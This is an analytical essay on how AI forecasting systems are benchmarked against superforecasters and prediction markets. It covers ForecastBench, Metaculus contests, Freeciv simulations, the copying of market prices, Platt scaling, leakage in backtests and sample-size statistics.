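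Good Judgment would prefer a contest on topics nominated by governments and companies, with different time horizons and chances to update forecasts. It also says that most of its clients want probabilities for several outcomes or a range of values, while ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions. These changes would be reasonable, though the company has a commercial interest in tests that suit its forecasters. The institute planned to add new dataset questions in autumn 2026, along with questions answered with quantiles, the values that a quantity has a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of staying below.

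### Whether skill carries over

FutureSearch's definition of a superhuman forecaster, in *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* (2024), requires randomly selected questions from a good platform. Random selection stops testers from picking favourable questions, but the sample still reflects what the platform's users like to ask about. Paleka and colleagues say that Polymarket has many questions about sport and cryptocurrency prices, and that Manifold has many personal ones, such as whether the question's author will go to the gym today. Forecasting markets generally focus more on the United States than on other countries.

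Other AI tests also have odd mixtures. The image-recognition test ImageNet includes many dog breeds, but what programs learn from it is useful for other images. Paleka and colleagues found little evidence that skill on forecasting benchmarks transfers in the same way, though they acknowledge that they have no proof that it doesn't.

The best recent evidence comes from *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), which tested language models on games they could not have read about. The games were played in Freeciv, a free computer strategy game in which several civilisations build cities, trade and fight. The researchers gave the models a report on a game at turn 60 and asked about later turns, for example whether a civilisation would have more than 25 cities at turn 240. They then let the game continue and scored the answers.

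Among 30 models, those that did well on ForecastBench's dataset questions also tended to do well on the game (a rank correlation of 0.43, where 1 would mean the same order). Some skill seems to carry over, but it may be general ability more than anything specific to forecasting, because a general index of AI capability predicted the game results at least as well (0.48). The 4,655 yes-or-no questions came from only 11 games, so many of the answers probably depended on one another.

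Human skill doesn't always carry over from one subject to another either. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on geopolitics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions about AI with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. In summer 2026, Alexander adds, the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by the end of the year, but AI then solved one.

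These errors probably aren't independent. Someone who underestimates the speed of AI research will be wrong about mathematics, programming and many other things, so a long list of failures may come from a single mistake. According to Alexander, some experts don't think AI is an exception to the usual methods.

### Rare, conditional and distant events

The average Brier score gives forecasters little credit for predicting rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test in which half the questions are coin flips and half are about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin flips scores 0.125. Another who has no special insight into the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin flips gets a better (lower) score of about 0.10. People worried about wars or pandemics might still prefer the first forecaster.

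Rare events are also hard to test because few of them happen, but a simulation can produce as many as the tester wants. Lee and colleagues cite an analysis of models' forecasts of how much gold each civilisation in Freeciv would have. The amount should fall below a model's 10% quantile about one time in ten, but for the most distant turns it did so about half the time, which means the models greatly underestimated the risk of bad outcomes.

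Governments often ask conditional questions, such as what will happen if they adopt a policy. Alexander reports that around late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found AI programs significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions, as if they didn't fully understand the idea. Several companies already sell conditional forecasts. The experts he spoke to thought the programs were still worse than top superforecasters but expected them to improve gradually. A new test was a few months away.

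Even a good conditional forecast may not show what a policy would cause. Alexander gives the example of a 2025 forecast of the 2027 economy if the Democrats win the 2026 elections. The forecast might be gloomy because a bad economy would help the Democrats win, rather than because they would damage the economy. To tell which, a tester would need to see the same world with the Democrats losing.

This is possible in Freeciv. Lee and colleagues copied a saved game, changed one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government, and let the new version run. The first results are hard to interpret. All nine models had a positive average "intervention gain", which presumably means that they forecast better when they knew about the change. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on the ordinary questions and 0.360 when a civilisation became a republic, which is much worse than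 always saying 50%. Its score was 0.165 when the questions had conditional wording but nothing in the game really changed, so the wording alone wasn't the problem. Lee and colleagues describe these experiments as demonstrations.

ForecastBench includes questions about events up to ten years ahead, but it began in 2024, and Good Judgment notes that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-range. By the time a ten-year forecast can be scored, the model that made it will be long out of date. Metaculus' contests between bots and Pros also use short-term questions.

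Lee and colleagues' models did become less accurate for more distant events. Their average Brier score was 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead and 0.287 at 150 turns, which is worse than always answering 50%, before improving slightly to 0.264 at 210 turns. The models could read the reports almost perfectly, so misunderstanding the current position doesn't explain the loss of accuracy. Unlike real governments, though, the game's civilisations follow fixed rules. The study also can't yet show whether people would do better over long horizons, because only ten people took part in the human trial, answering 24 questions about two games.

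## Which humans and market prices the AI is compared with

A program may beat a human forecast only because the human forecast is poor. Testers often use existing human forecasts from a website or an earlier study, and these vary widely in quality.

### Play-money prices

*Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* (Hsieh, Fu and Chen, 2024) compared a group of GPT-4o agents with play-money prices on Manifold. One agent planned the work, and others searched Google or ran simulations for it. On 201 questions, the median of three runs had a Brier score of 0.169, and the Manifold prices scored 0.172. Hsieh and colleagues concluded that their method could outperform human predictions.

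Hsieh and colleagues collected the Manifold prices on 15 April 2024. Their program used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May, so it must have made its forecasts at least four weeks after that date, when most of the questions had resolved. They limited its searches to pages from before 15 April, but such limits often let through later information, which the people on Manifold did not have.

The prices may also have been poor forecasts. Hsieh and colleagues had GPT-4 remove questions that didn't have a yes-or-no answer or weren't about an outside event, but they set no minimum number of traders. Manifold's software moves the price after every bet, so the price in a market with only three traders may reflect little more than the last one's opinion. Prices that are typically 10 percentage points away from the best available estimate have Brier scores about 0.01 worse than that estimate, a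 difference more than three times the program's lead.

One of the questions was "Will ETH close above 3700?", where ETH is the cryptocurrency ether. The question came with no background or resolution criteria, although ether trades around the clock and has no official closing price. Probably few people researched it carefully.

The results also hint that this crowd was weak. When Hsieh and colleagues ran Halawi and colleagues' older method on the same questions with GPT-4o, it scored 0.177, only 0.005 behind the prices. It had trailed the crowd by 0.030 in Halawi and colleagues' own test. The newer model probably explains part of the improvement, and leaked information may explain some too, but a weaker crowd would also narrow the gap. Hsieh and colleagues cite a Metaculus analysis as evidence that crowds are hard to beat, but it is weak evidence about Manifold questions with only a handful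 of traders.

### The superforecasters of July 2024

ForecastBench compares AI with much stronger human forecasters, but they made their forecasts only once, on 21 July 2024. There were 39 of them, according to *The copier line*, an August 2026 analysis by the pseudonymous author Dominus. They answered 90 market questions, of which 57 had resolved by the time of the analysis, so half of their overall score depends on only those 57.

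Good Judgment objects to the way the Forecasting Research Institute collected the forecasts. The superforecasters had to answer many questions in a short time, and they didn't work in teams. About eight people answered each question. The company says that even a basic client order gets at least 16 superforecasters, who can update their forecasts as news comes in, and "red teams" that look for flaws in the reasoning. It also cites randomised trials from the original Good Judgment Project, in which teams consistently did better than individuals.

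The complaint about updating seems weak, because ForecastBench also takes only one forecast per market question from the programs. Time pressure and the lack of teamwork are more serious, since both probably made the superforecasters less accurate, though nobody knows by how much. The closest evidence comes from Metaculus, where the ten Pros can discuss every question together. They beat the best bots by only 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, so teamwork did not give them a clear lead.

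Good Judgment cites Metaculus for the opposite conclusion, quoting in July 2026 a statement that the Pros had won every quarterly contest "by a large margin". That was reasonably accurate up to mid-2025, but the Pros' lead in spring 2026 was too small to be statistically significant. AI programs have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, against people forecasting at the same time.

The company stands to gain if readers believe its full service is better than what ForecastBench measured. It says language models have not matched its superforecasters in client work. It admits that the sample is small, and outsiders can't check the claim.

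The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't dispute that the baseline is becoming outdated, and has promised a new round of superforecaster predictions partly for that reason. Good Judgment expects that another one-off round would become outdated too.

Whoever runs a new round must also decide whether the superforecasters may use AI. Good Judgment already uses it for tasks ranging from writing questions to writing reports. A ban would make the human side less like the forecasters a client can hire today, but without one the human score would partly measure AI.

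For market questions, the extrapolation from 2024 to 2026 depends on market prices. The superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173 on their 57 questions, scoring 0.0830 to the market's 0.1003. Cassi's program beat the market by 0.0220 on later questions. The margins are comparable only if the markets were about equally hard to beat in both periods. Cassi's margin is more impressive than it looks if prices have become more accurate since 2024, and less impressive if more of the questions now come from markets with few traders.

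Forecasters tend to gain more on the market when the price is near 50% than when it is near 0% or 100%, so the superforecasters might have been lucky in the questions they got. Dominus corrected for this, and their margin changed only from 0.0173 to 0.0179. The correction doesn't show whether the markets themselves have improved.

### One program against a group

When the Forecasting Research Institute posted its October 2025 ForecastBench results on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader pointed out that it was comparing a single language model with the median of a group of superforecasters. Since a group's median usually beats most of its members, the reader thought it would be fairer to compare one model with one superforecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of superforecasters.

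This complaint was reasonable for plain models such as GPT-4.5. It applies much less to the programs that caught up in 2026, because many of them also combine multiple forecasts. For example, Cassi's program combines several models, and Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster pools ten runs of one model.

Averaging several runs of the same model improves its forecasts modestly. Alur and colleagues found that a single run of their program, picked at random for each question, scored 0.1182 on 498 ForecastBench questions, while the average of ten runs scored 0.1140. The gain is presumably small because the runs make many of the same mistakes.

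The way a tester combines people's answers can also change the result. Superforecasters scored 0.1110 when the tester took the median of their answers and 0.1123 with the mean. The difference was much larger for the general public, which scored 0.1450 with the median and 0.1586 with the mean, so using the mean makes the public look considerably worse. The institute uses the median, which makes both groups harder to beat.

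The right comparison group depends on the claim. A company deciding whether to replace a team of forecasters needs to compare the AI with that team. For testing whether AI forecasts better than any individual, a ranking such as Metaculus' for summer 2026, in which individual Pros took the top four places, is more useful. Even in that ranking, one "bot" may combine dozens of calls to several models.

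### Repeating the shown price

ForecastBench's market questions come with the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. If that price implies a 70% chance that a government will survive until December, a program can answer 70% instead of making its own estimate. Market prices are usually fairly accurate, so a program that copies them gets a decent score without any forecasting skill.

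GPT-4.5 came close to copying the market prices it was shown. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, according to the institute's figures, which Good Judgment quotes. It matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within about 0.5 percentage points of the price.

Some models would have done better if they had copied market prices more closely. Alur and colleagues looked at 76 market questions from ForecastBench's original test. The model with the best overall results in that test scored 0.109 on these questions, although it had seen the market prices, which scored 0.096 (lower is better).

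Alur and colleagues then ran their own program on these questions with and without the price, and with and without searches.

| Information available | Price hidden | Price shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No searches | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Its own searches | 0.085 | 0.075 |

Seeing the market price improved the program's score by 0.013 without searches and by 0.010 with them. Without searches, the program's adjustments to the price still left it with a worse score than the 0.096 it would have earned by repeating the price. With searches, it beat the price even when it couldn't see it. But these were past questions, and leaked information may have improved its score with searches.

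Giving a program the market price can therefore hide large differences in skill. Alur and colleagues warn that this matters most for subjects that have no market. For example, a manager who wants to know whether a supplier will go bankrupt this year probably has no market price to give the program.

### The copier line

Dominus calculated the score a forecaster would get on ForecastBench by copying every market price. The analysis covers 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions. Readers don't know who Dominus is, but they can check the calculation because the code and the benchmark's data are public.

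The institute's leaderboard converts Brier scores to a Brier Index. For market questions, the conversion is

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(C + d))

where d is the forecaster's Brier score minus the market's score on the same questions, and C is the market's average score over all the benchmark's market questions. In August 2026, C was 0.0769. The benchmark uses the market's price on the day forecasts are due, so a forecaster who submitted that price would have a d of zero and an index of 72.26.

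Forecasters instead see the price from ten days earlier, which scores about 0.0076 worse. Adding 0.0076 to C gives an index of 70.93. Dominus calls this the copier line, the score a forecaster would get by handing back the prices in the questions.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
| --- | --- |
| ForecastBench's own models, price hidden | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, price shown | 68.1 |
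| Copying the shown price | 70.93 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's program | 76.6 |

The first two rows are medians for models that the institute runs on the same questions with and without the market price. Hiding the price lowered the score in 29 of 30 runs, typically by about 16 points. That left the models barely above 50, the score for answering 50% to every question. But these are plain models with basic prompts, and a program that can search for news should lose fewer points, as the AIA Forecaster did.

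Dominus also tested each of 527 entries separately against the market price on the due date. Of these, 442 scored significantly worse than the price, and none scored significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. *The copier line* mistakenly describes this as a comparison with the price that the entries were shown. That price is older and easier to beat, so probably fewer than 442 entries did significantly worse than it.

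On the leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries scored no higher than 70.93, so about three-quarters of them did no better than copying the shown price would have.

Cassi's program and the superforecasters came closest to clearly beating the market, each with a statistically significant lead before the correction. Dominus thinks it is fair to skip the correction for these two because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. This argument is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start, but less so for Cassi's program, which the institute had singled out for ranking first on much of the same data. But using the due-date price makes the test harsher than necessary. Against the shown price, Cassi's lead would be roughly 0.030 instead of 0.022.

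The superforecasters also saw the market prices on all 90 of their market questions. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Both sides started with the same kind of help, so Good Judgment's complaint about copying doesn't make the comparison unfair to its forecasters. But the complaint is a good reason to doubt that a person's or a program's high score reflects independent judgement.

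Cassi can't have earned its 76.6 simply by copying either price, because both would have scored well below that. But a program could still rely heavily on markets. It could beat a Manifold price based on five traders by copying the price for the same question on Polymarket, where thousands of people have bet. Good Judgment suspects the top programs of "aggregating market prices with extra steps", and the leaderboard can't rule this out.

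Some other leading entries also stay very close to the market price. An anonymous entry called red-lizard was within half a percentage point of it on 67% of its forecasts. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because half of the benchmark's market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, and two good forecasters working independently would often agree on those. Dominus notes that a resemblance to the price doesn't show how a program produced its forecast.

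The index can also mislead readers who compare scores from different months. In April 2026, Good Judgment reported that the superforecasters led the nearest program on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although they hadn't made any new forecasts and their margin over the market was the same. Their score fell because C had risen by more than a third as harder questions entered the pool. Comparing their April score with a program's August score would therefore make the program look much further behind than it was.

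Dominus recommends that the institute mark the copier line on its leaderboard. This would take almost no work and would let readers see at a glance which forecasters had improved on the market price.

### The Financial Times test on interest rates

A financial market with many professional traders is much harder to beat than the market on a typical Manifold question. In July 2026 the Financial Times compared an AI system's forecasts of US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions with those of the market and superforecasters. This account comes from Good Judgment's summary, which is favourable to its own forecasters.

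The newspaper backtested the AI on decisions from November 2024 onwards, with controls to stop it from using what it had learned in training about later events. The AI matched the market. Any remaining leaks of that information would have helped the AI, so the test is not evidence that it was better than the market.

The system seems to have caught up partly by using market prices. According to its explanation for the April 2026 meeting, it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, it started from Polymarket and CME FedWatch, a tool that converts interest-rate futures prices into probabilities. The Financial Times concluded that the system lacked the judgement to see where the market was wrong.

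Good Judgment contrasts this with its superforecasters, who gave a 100% chance of a rate cut in September 2025. The market was in the low 90s, and the AI was below 90% for a time before it moved close to the others. The Fed did cut rates, so the superforecasters were closest, but their advantage was tiny. A forecast of 92% has a Brier penalty of only 0.0064 when the event happens. The Fed normally makes eight scheduled decisions a year, so the test can have covered only about 14. This meeting therefore improved the superforecasters' average Brier score, where lower is better, by less than 0.0005 relative to the market's. If the Fed had not cut rates, their 100% forecast would have added about 0.07 to that average.

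Most Fed decisions are largely expected by the time of the meeting. *Kalshi maintains a ‘perfect forecast record’ in predicting Fed rate decisions* (Angelo, 2026) reports on a study that found the prediction market Kalshi had a perfect record and beat professional forecasters. When a market's favourite wins every time, another forecaster can beat it only by being more confident in the same outcome. The September 2024 decision did divide forecasters, with the probability of a cut of more than a quarter of a point at 52% two days beforehand. The Financial Times test began two months too late to include that decision.

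The superforecasters' longer record is better evidence than one meeting, because three years of results are harder to put down to luck. According to Good Judgment's *Alternative data*, the Financial Times found that the superforecasters were on average 30% more accurate than futures markets on Fed decisions in 2024 and 2025. In an excerpt in Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar*, the newspaper said that they had also beaten the market in 2023. However, a 30% advantage can be very small in absolute terms if both sides are nearly always right. Futures prices are also not pure forecasts, because traders use futures to insure against changes in interest rates.

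Good Judgment argues that an AI anchored to market trackers "structurally cannot" resist an overreaction by the market. It cites the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures swung sharply towards no more rate rises and the superforecasters correctly kept their forecast unchanged. The argument holds for a program that simply follows the trackers, but developers can hide market prices from a program and test how well it forecasts without them, as Alur and colleagues did in one test.

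### Adding to the market

A program that is less accurate than the market can still be useful if its forecasts contain information that market prices don't. Alur and colleagues looked for such information in the AIA Forecaster's forecasts, using 322 prediction markets on politics, economics and technology that resolved in April and May 2025. The program forecast each market at five dates, which gave 1,610 questions.

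The market scored 0.111, better than the program's 0.126. If the two were equally accurate, a gap this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the evidence that the market was better is fairly strong but not conclusive. It may be somewhat weaker because the five forecasts on each market all depend on the same event.

Alur and colleagues then looked for the best weighted average of the two forecasts, which put about two-thirds of the weight on the market and one-third on the program. For example, a market price of 60% and a program forecast of 90% would combine to about 70%. This combination scored 0.106, better than either forecast alone.

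A weaker forecaster can improve a stronger one because they make different mistakes. If the program has weight w, the combined score is

w²A + (1 − w)²M + 2w(1 − w)X

where A and M are the Brier scores of the program and the market. X measures how much their errors overlap. To find it, subtract the outcome from each forecast, multiply the two results, and average over all the questions. Giving the program a little weight improves on the market whenever X is smaller than M. Working backwards from the published scores, X was about 0.096 here, compared with the market's 0.111.

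Halawi and colleagues had found a smaller gain of this kind when they combined their program with the crowd. Both results come from past events, whose answers can leak into a program's search results. A leaked answer would give the program information that the market lacked at the time, so even rare leaks would make the combination look better. Alur and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of search results leaked anything, but the gain they were trying to explain was only 0.005.

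Some of the markets also weren't very liquid. Alur and colleagues excluded markets with fewer than 5,000 contracts traded, but each contract normally pays at most a dollar, so a market could qualify with only a few thousand dollars at stake. A program might have less to add to the prices in larger markets.

On the 76 ForecastBench questions, by contrast, the best combination gave 87% of the weight to the program and did slightly worse than the program alone. Alur and colleagues concluded that the market price added nothing there. But the program had seen the price before it made the forecasts that scored 0.075, so those forecasts already included any information the price provided.

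Alur and colleagues' live test avoids both problems. For a week in August 2025, the program made nightly forecasts on open markets without access to their prices. On the 64 markets that closed by 26 August, it scored 0.100 and the market scored 0.111 (lower is better). The sample is too small to show that the program was better, but it suggests the program could forecast about as well as these markets without copying them. Without search, the program scored 0.361 on the same markets, much worse than answering 50% every time.

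## Score adjustments, sample size and luck

Before any adjustment, FiveThirtyNine scored 0.0999 on the 177 questions in its test, worse than the Metaculus crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better). Phan and colleagues then applied a statistical correction called Platt scaling to the program's probabilities, which improved its score to 0.0934. They did not correct the crowd's forecasts in the same way, and the program's final lead of 0.0018 is far too small to measure reliably with 177 questions.

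### Platt scaling

Some forecasters are habitually too cautious. If the events they rate at 80% happen 89% of the time, they would score better by saying 89%, and anyone who notices the pattern can make the change for them. Platt scaling does this with a formula:

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

Here p is the original probability, p′ is the adjusted one, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. The developer chooses a and b to fit past questions whose outcomes are known. A value of a above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, and b shifts all forecasts towards Yes or No.

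If a is 1.5 and b is zero, a forecast of 80% becomes 89%. The 80% forecast means odds of 4 to 1, and raising 4 to the power of 1.5 gives odds of 8 to 1, or 89%. A forecast of 20% becomes 11%, and 50% stays the same. If events forecast at 80% actually happen 89% of the time, the change improves the expected Brier score on those forecasts by about 0.008.

FiveThirtyNine gained 0.0065. Metaculus found a larger gain, 0.016, when it applied Platt scaling to yes-or-no forecasts from the bots in its own contests.

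The correction itself is legitimate as long as the developer fits a and b on questions outside the test. But crowds can be too cautious as well. If three people each know a different reason why a minister might resign, and each gives a 70% chance, their average is 70%, though someone who knew all three reasons would probably go higher.

FutureSearch's objection to the one-sided adjustment matters because the crowd needed to improve by only 0.0018 to match the program, a little over a quarter of what the program gained from the adjustment. But if the crowd was already well calibrated, Platt scaling would hardly have improved its score, and the program would have kept its tiny lead.

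Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster also trailed the superforecasters until its supervisor model and Platt scaling adjusted its forecasts. In this comparison too, the superforecasters' median was not adjusted.

### Why "not statistically different" does not mean "equal"

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, also reported a tie between AI and a Metaculus crowd. The test was live, so no answers could leak. They asked each of 12 language models 31 questions, three times each, within two days of each question opening. For each question, they compared the median of all the models' answers with the median human forecast at about the same time. The tournament attracted 925 people, though not everyone answered every question.

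The models scored 0.20 and the people 0.19, with a p-value of 0.850. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two sides were equally good. A low value is evidence of a difference. In a small test, almost any two forecasters will produce a high value unless they differ greatly in skill, so a high value is not evidence that they are equally good.

The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the gap from about 0.07 in the models' favour to about 0.09 in the people's. The data are therefore consistent with a tie, but also with a human lead larger than the 0.06 that separated the human crowd from someone who always said 50%. Schoenegger and colleagues compared the two sets of scores as if they came from different questions. Comparing them question by question might have narrowed the interval, because questions that are hard for one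 side are usually hard for the other.

To show that two forecasters are about equal, a tester needs an equivalence test. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. If the test rules out both that the first forecaster is worse by at least the margin and that it is better by at least the margin, the tester can call the two equivalent within that margin.

Schoenegger and colleagues ran such a test with a margin of 0.081, and the models passed. They had not planned the test in advance and acknowledged that the margin was "quite wide". Under this margin, the human crowd and a constant 50% forecast also counted as equivalent. FutureSearch worked out other odd consequences. Someone who knew every answer in advance would be equivalent to someone who gave about 72% to everything that happened and 28% to everything that didn't. A team of superforecasters scoring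 0.146 would be equivalent to the general membership of Good Judgment's public forecasting site, which scored 0.195.

The margin came from a convention in psychology, where half a standard deviation counts as a medium-sized effect. This is a bad way to choose a margin for forecasting, because more erratic scores produce a larger standard deviation, which makes it easier to call the forecasters equal.

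In the study, the combined models did beat the constant 50% forecast (p = 0.026), which GPT-4 alone had failed to do in earlier work. The models also leaned towards Yes. Their average forecast was 57%, but only 14 of the 31 questions resolved Yes.

In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 the median human forecast and let them revise their own. GPT-4 improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2 from 0.22 to 0.15. Simply averaging each model's first forecast with the human median did slightly better, at 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2. The evidence for this last comparison is weaker than the p-values suggest, because the researchers counted three runs on each of 31 questions as 93 separate results.

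A later study, *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), found that a crowd of models fell well short of an active prediction market. It attributes the earlier tie to a weaker human opponent, a panel of generalists who all answered at once without seeing one another's views. That is only partly right, because the Metaculus forecasters could see the crowd's forecast on about half of the 31 questions. But the human medians came from the first days of each question, before people had much time to react to one another or to news. With only 31 questions, chance alone could also explain the tie.

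### How many questions a test needs

The number of questions needed to detect a real difference between two forecasters is roughly

n ≈ 7.8 × s² / d²

where d is the true gap between their average Brier scores and s is the standard deviation of the gap from question to question. The 7.8 comes from two conventions. A result counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.05, and the test should have an 80% chance of finding a difference that really exists.

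Because d is squared, small gaps take many more questions to detect. If s is 0.1, detecting a gap of 0.01 takes about 780 questions, and detecting a gap of 0.005 takes four times as many. With the same s, a test of 177 questions can reliably detect only gaps of about 0.02 or larger.

The value of 0.1 is an assumption, but it can be checked against published results. *The copier line* gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.0016 to 0.0354 for the superforecasters' lead over the market on 57 ForecastBench questions. The width of that interval implies an s of about 0.065. Liptay and colleagues state that 1,417 questions can detect a difference of 0.004, which implies a similar s, about 0.05, if they used the same conventions.

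Both figures probably come from forecasters who were more alike than a program and a crowd are. The superforecasters had seen the market price, and Liptay and colleagues built their backtest to compare AI agents. Two forecasters working independently will disagree more, so 0.1 may be more accurate for them. The table uses both values.

| Comparison | Gap | Questions needed if s = 0.1 | If s = 0.065 |
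| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 and superforecasters | 0.05 | 31 | 13 |
| GPT-4.5 and superforecasters | 0.02 | 195 | 82 |
| AIA Forecaster and superforecasters | 0.0034 | 6,700 | 2,900 |
| FiveThirtyNine and the Metaculus crowd | 0.0018 | 24,000 | 10,000 |

Phan and colleagues would have needed at least fifty times as many questions to show that their program's lead was not due to luck. Metaculus did not have that many suitable questions.

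These numbers also hold only if the questions are independent. Related questions, such as the 15 Metaculus asked in 2024 about which countries would confirm cases of a new mpox strain, provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

A standard correction multiplies the number of questions needed by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of questions in each related group and r is the correlation between their results. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 2.2, so the number needed rises from 780 to about 1,700.

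Since nobody knows the true correlations, Metaculus uses a rule of thumb. In a group of N logically related questions, such as whether a figure will pass 0, 1 or 2, each question gets a weight of log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1). Three such questions count as one and a half, and 64 questions about which team will win a basketball championship count as about six. When Metaculus applied its weights to the bots' rankings in September 2024, a simple GPT-4o bot rose from 13th to 6th. Another bot fell from 18th to 36th, although it had answered more than a hundred questions. Because a reasonable change in the weights moved these bots so far, the ranking is weak evidence of which bots are better.

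### Close results in live tests

In summer 2026 the Metaculus Pros beat the bot team by 0.26 points per question, and Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935. This means that if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of 0.26 or more 93.5% of the time, not that there is a 93.5% chance they are equally good.

The p-value and the gap imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly −6.5 to 6. This means that on questions where the Pros gave the true outcome 70%, the bots might typically have given it anything from 66% to 74%. The spring interval was only a little over half as wide, so the summer result is weaker evidence that the teams are close in skill, even though it was closer to a tie.

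More seasons would help, but only slowly. The spread of the spring scores suggests that it would take more than 1,600 questions to confirm a true lead of 1.25 points, the size of the Pros' lead that season. The Pros answered 99 questions in spring, so reaching that total would take about 17 seasons at the same rate, and the models would change completely in that time.

On ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute gives a p-value of 0.41 for the difference between Cassi AI's program and the superforecasters. It comes from a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new sets of questions at random from the real ones and measures how much the result varies. The 0.41 is one-sided, meaning it counts chance gaps in one direction only. Wilson's 0.935 is two-sided, and on that scale Cassi's figure would be about 0.8 and the figures for xAI and Google DeepMind about 0.3.

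"Parity" here means only that there is no statistically significant difference between the scores. A program can reach it by forecasting very well or by having a short record, because margins of error are wider with fewer resolved questions. Parity is plausible for Cassi because the scores are close. An equivalence test with a margin of, say, 0.01 would be more convincing, but the July announcement doesn't include one.

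The Metaculus Cup is even noisier because it has only about fifty questions. Comparing Brier scores on that many questions could reliably detect a gap of about 0.04, or 0.026 with the smaller value of s. That is enough to distinguish superforecasters from GPT-4, but not from GPT-4.5. Astral Codex Ten notes that every forecasting contest involves "a heavy dose of luck" and concludes from the spring Cup, where an AI came third, that people and programs are in a dead heat. But if luck matters that much, the AI's third place can't show whether the two are tied or people are better.

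The sequence of Cup results is better evidence. Luck could explain any one placing, but it is unlikely to explain the best AI's steady climb from eighth to first over four seasons.

Organisers have been slow to tell contestants how much luck is involved. After Bridgewater used a Metaculus contest to look for students to recruit, it asked how much the rankings would change if Metaculus ran the contest again, and whether finishing fifth was really better than finishing tenth, but Metaculus had no ready answer.

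### Sixteen Senate races

The problem affects human forecasters' claims too. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the company's forecasts for 16 US Senate races with Polymarket's prices on the day before the November election. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101. These scores assume that the Democrat, Mary Peltola, would win Alaska, which was still too close to call. If she lost, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130.

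The company published the probabilities for several races, which makes it possible to see where the lead came from.

| Race (won by the Democrat) | Superforecasters | Polymarket | Superforecasters' gain in squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iowa | 52% | 43% | 0.095 |
| South Carolina | 30% | 26% | 0.058 |
| Ohio | 85% | 74% | 0.045 |
| Michigan | 84% | 75% | 0.037 |
| Kansas | 55% | 53% | 0.018 |

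The gains add up to 0.25, slightly more than the superforecasters' total lead across the 16 races (16 × 0.015 = 0.24), so Polymarket was very slightly ahead on the other eleven races combined.

Iowa alone accounted for well over a third of the superforecasters' lead, though they considered the race nearly a coin flip. If the Democrat had lost there, the lead would have shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004. If the Democrats had lost Michigan as well, Polymarket would have won the comparison.

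Even if the races were independent, the lead would be only about twice its standard error, which is borderline for significance, and they weren't independent. The superforecasters gave the Democrat a better chance than Polymarket did in all five races, and 2026 was a very good year for Democrats. The superforecasters may have predicted this when the market didn't. That would be real skill, but it would be one good judgement about the national mood instead of five about separate states. A forecaster who simply favoured Democrats would have gained in the same races.

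Good Judgment doesn't give a significance test. It also decides which of its comparisons to publish, and because it sells forecasts, it has less reason to publicise a defeat than a win. It didn't pick the most flattering date for Kansas, though. A week earlier, Polymarket had given the winner there a 38% chance and the superforecasters had given 52%, so the earlier forecasts would have shown a much larger gain in that race.

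### Many entries and one winner

Luck matters more when there are many contestants, because the winner is usually someone who was both good and lucky. Metaculus explains this with coins. If you toss one coin five times and get five heads, you might suspect that it is biased, but if you toss 100 fair coins five times each, you should expect about three of them to come up heads every time.

If a developer enters 20 equally good versions of a program in a 50-question contest and s is 0.1, chance will typically move each version's score by about 0.014. If the versions' errors are independent, the top-scoring version will look, on average, about 0.026 better than it really is, which is more than the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters. In practice the versions would share many errors, which would reduce the effect but not remove it.

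Of the 173 bots on Metaculus in spring 2026, Metaculus ran 62 itself, and eleven of those used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different ways of searching for news. One of the eleven had to finish first, but Metaculus concluded that the differences in their results could all be noise. An outside developer who entered eleven bots and advertised only the best one would have made the result look more impressive. On ForecastBench, xAI and Torchcast also each had several entries near the top in July.

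Schoenegger and colleagues tested 12 models in 2024. The best, GPT-4, scored 0.15, better than the human crowd's 0.19, but the difference was not significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. With three tests, a p-value has to be below 0.017. With the 527 entries that *The copier line* compares with market prices, it would have to be below 0.000095. The analysis drew only 2,000 bootstrap samples per entry, so the smallest p-value it could measure was 0.0005, and no entry could have passed, however accurate its forecasts were.

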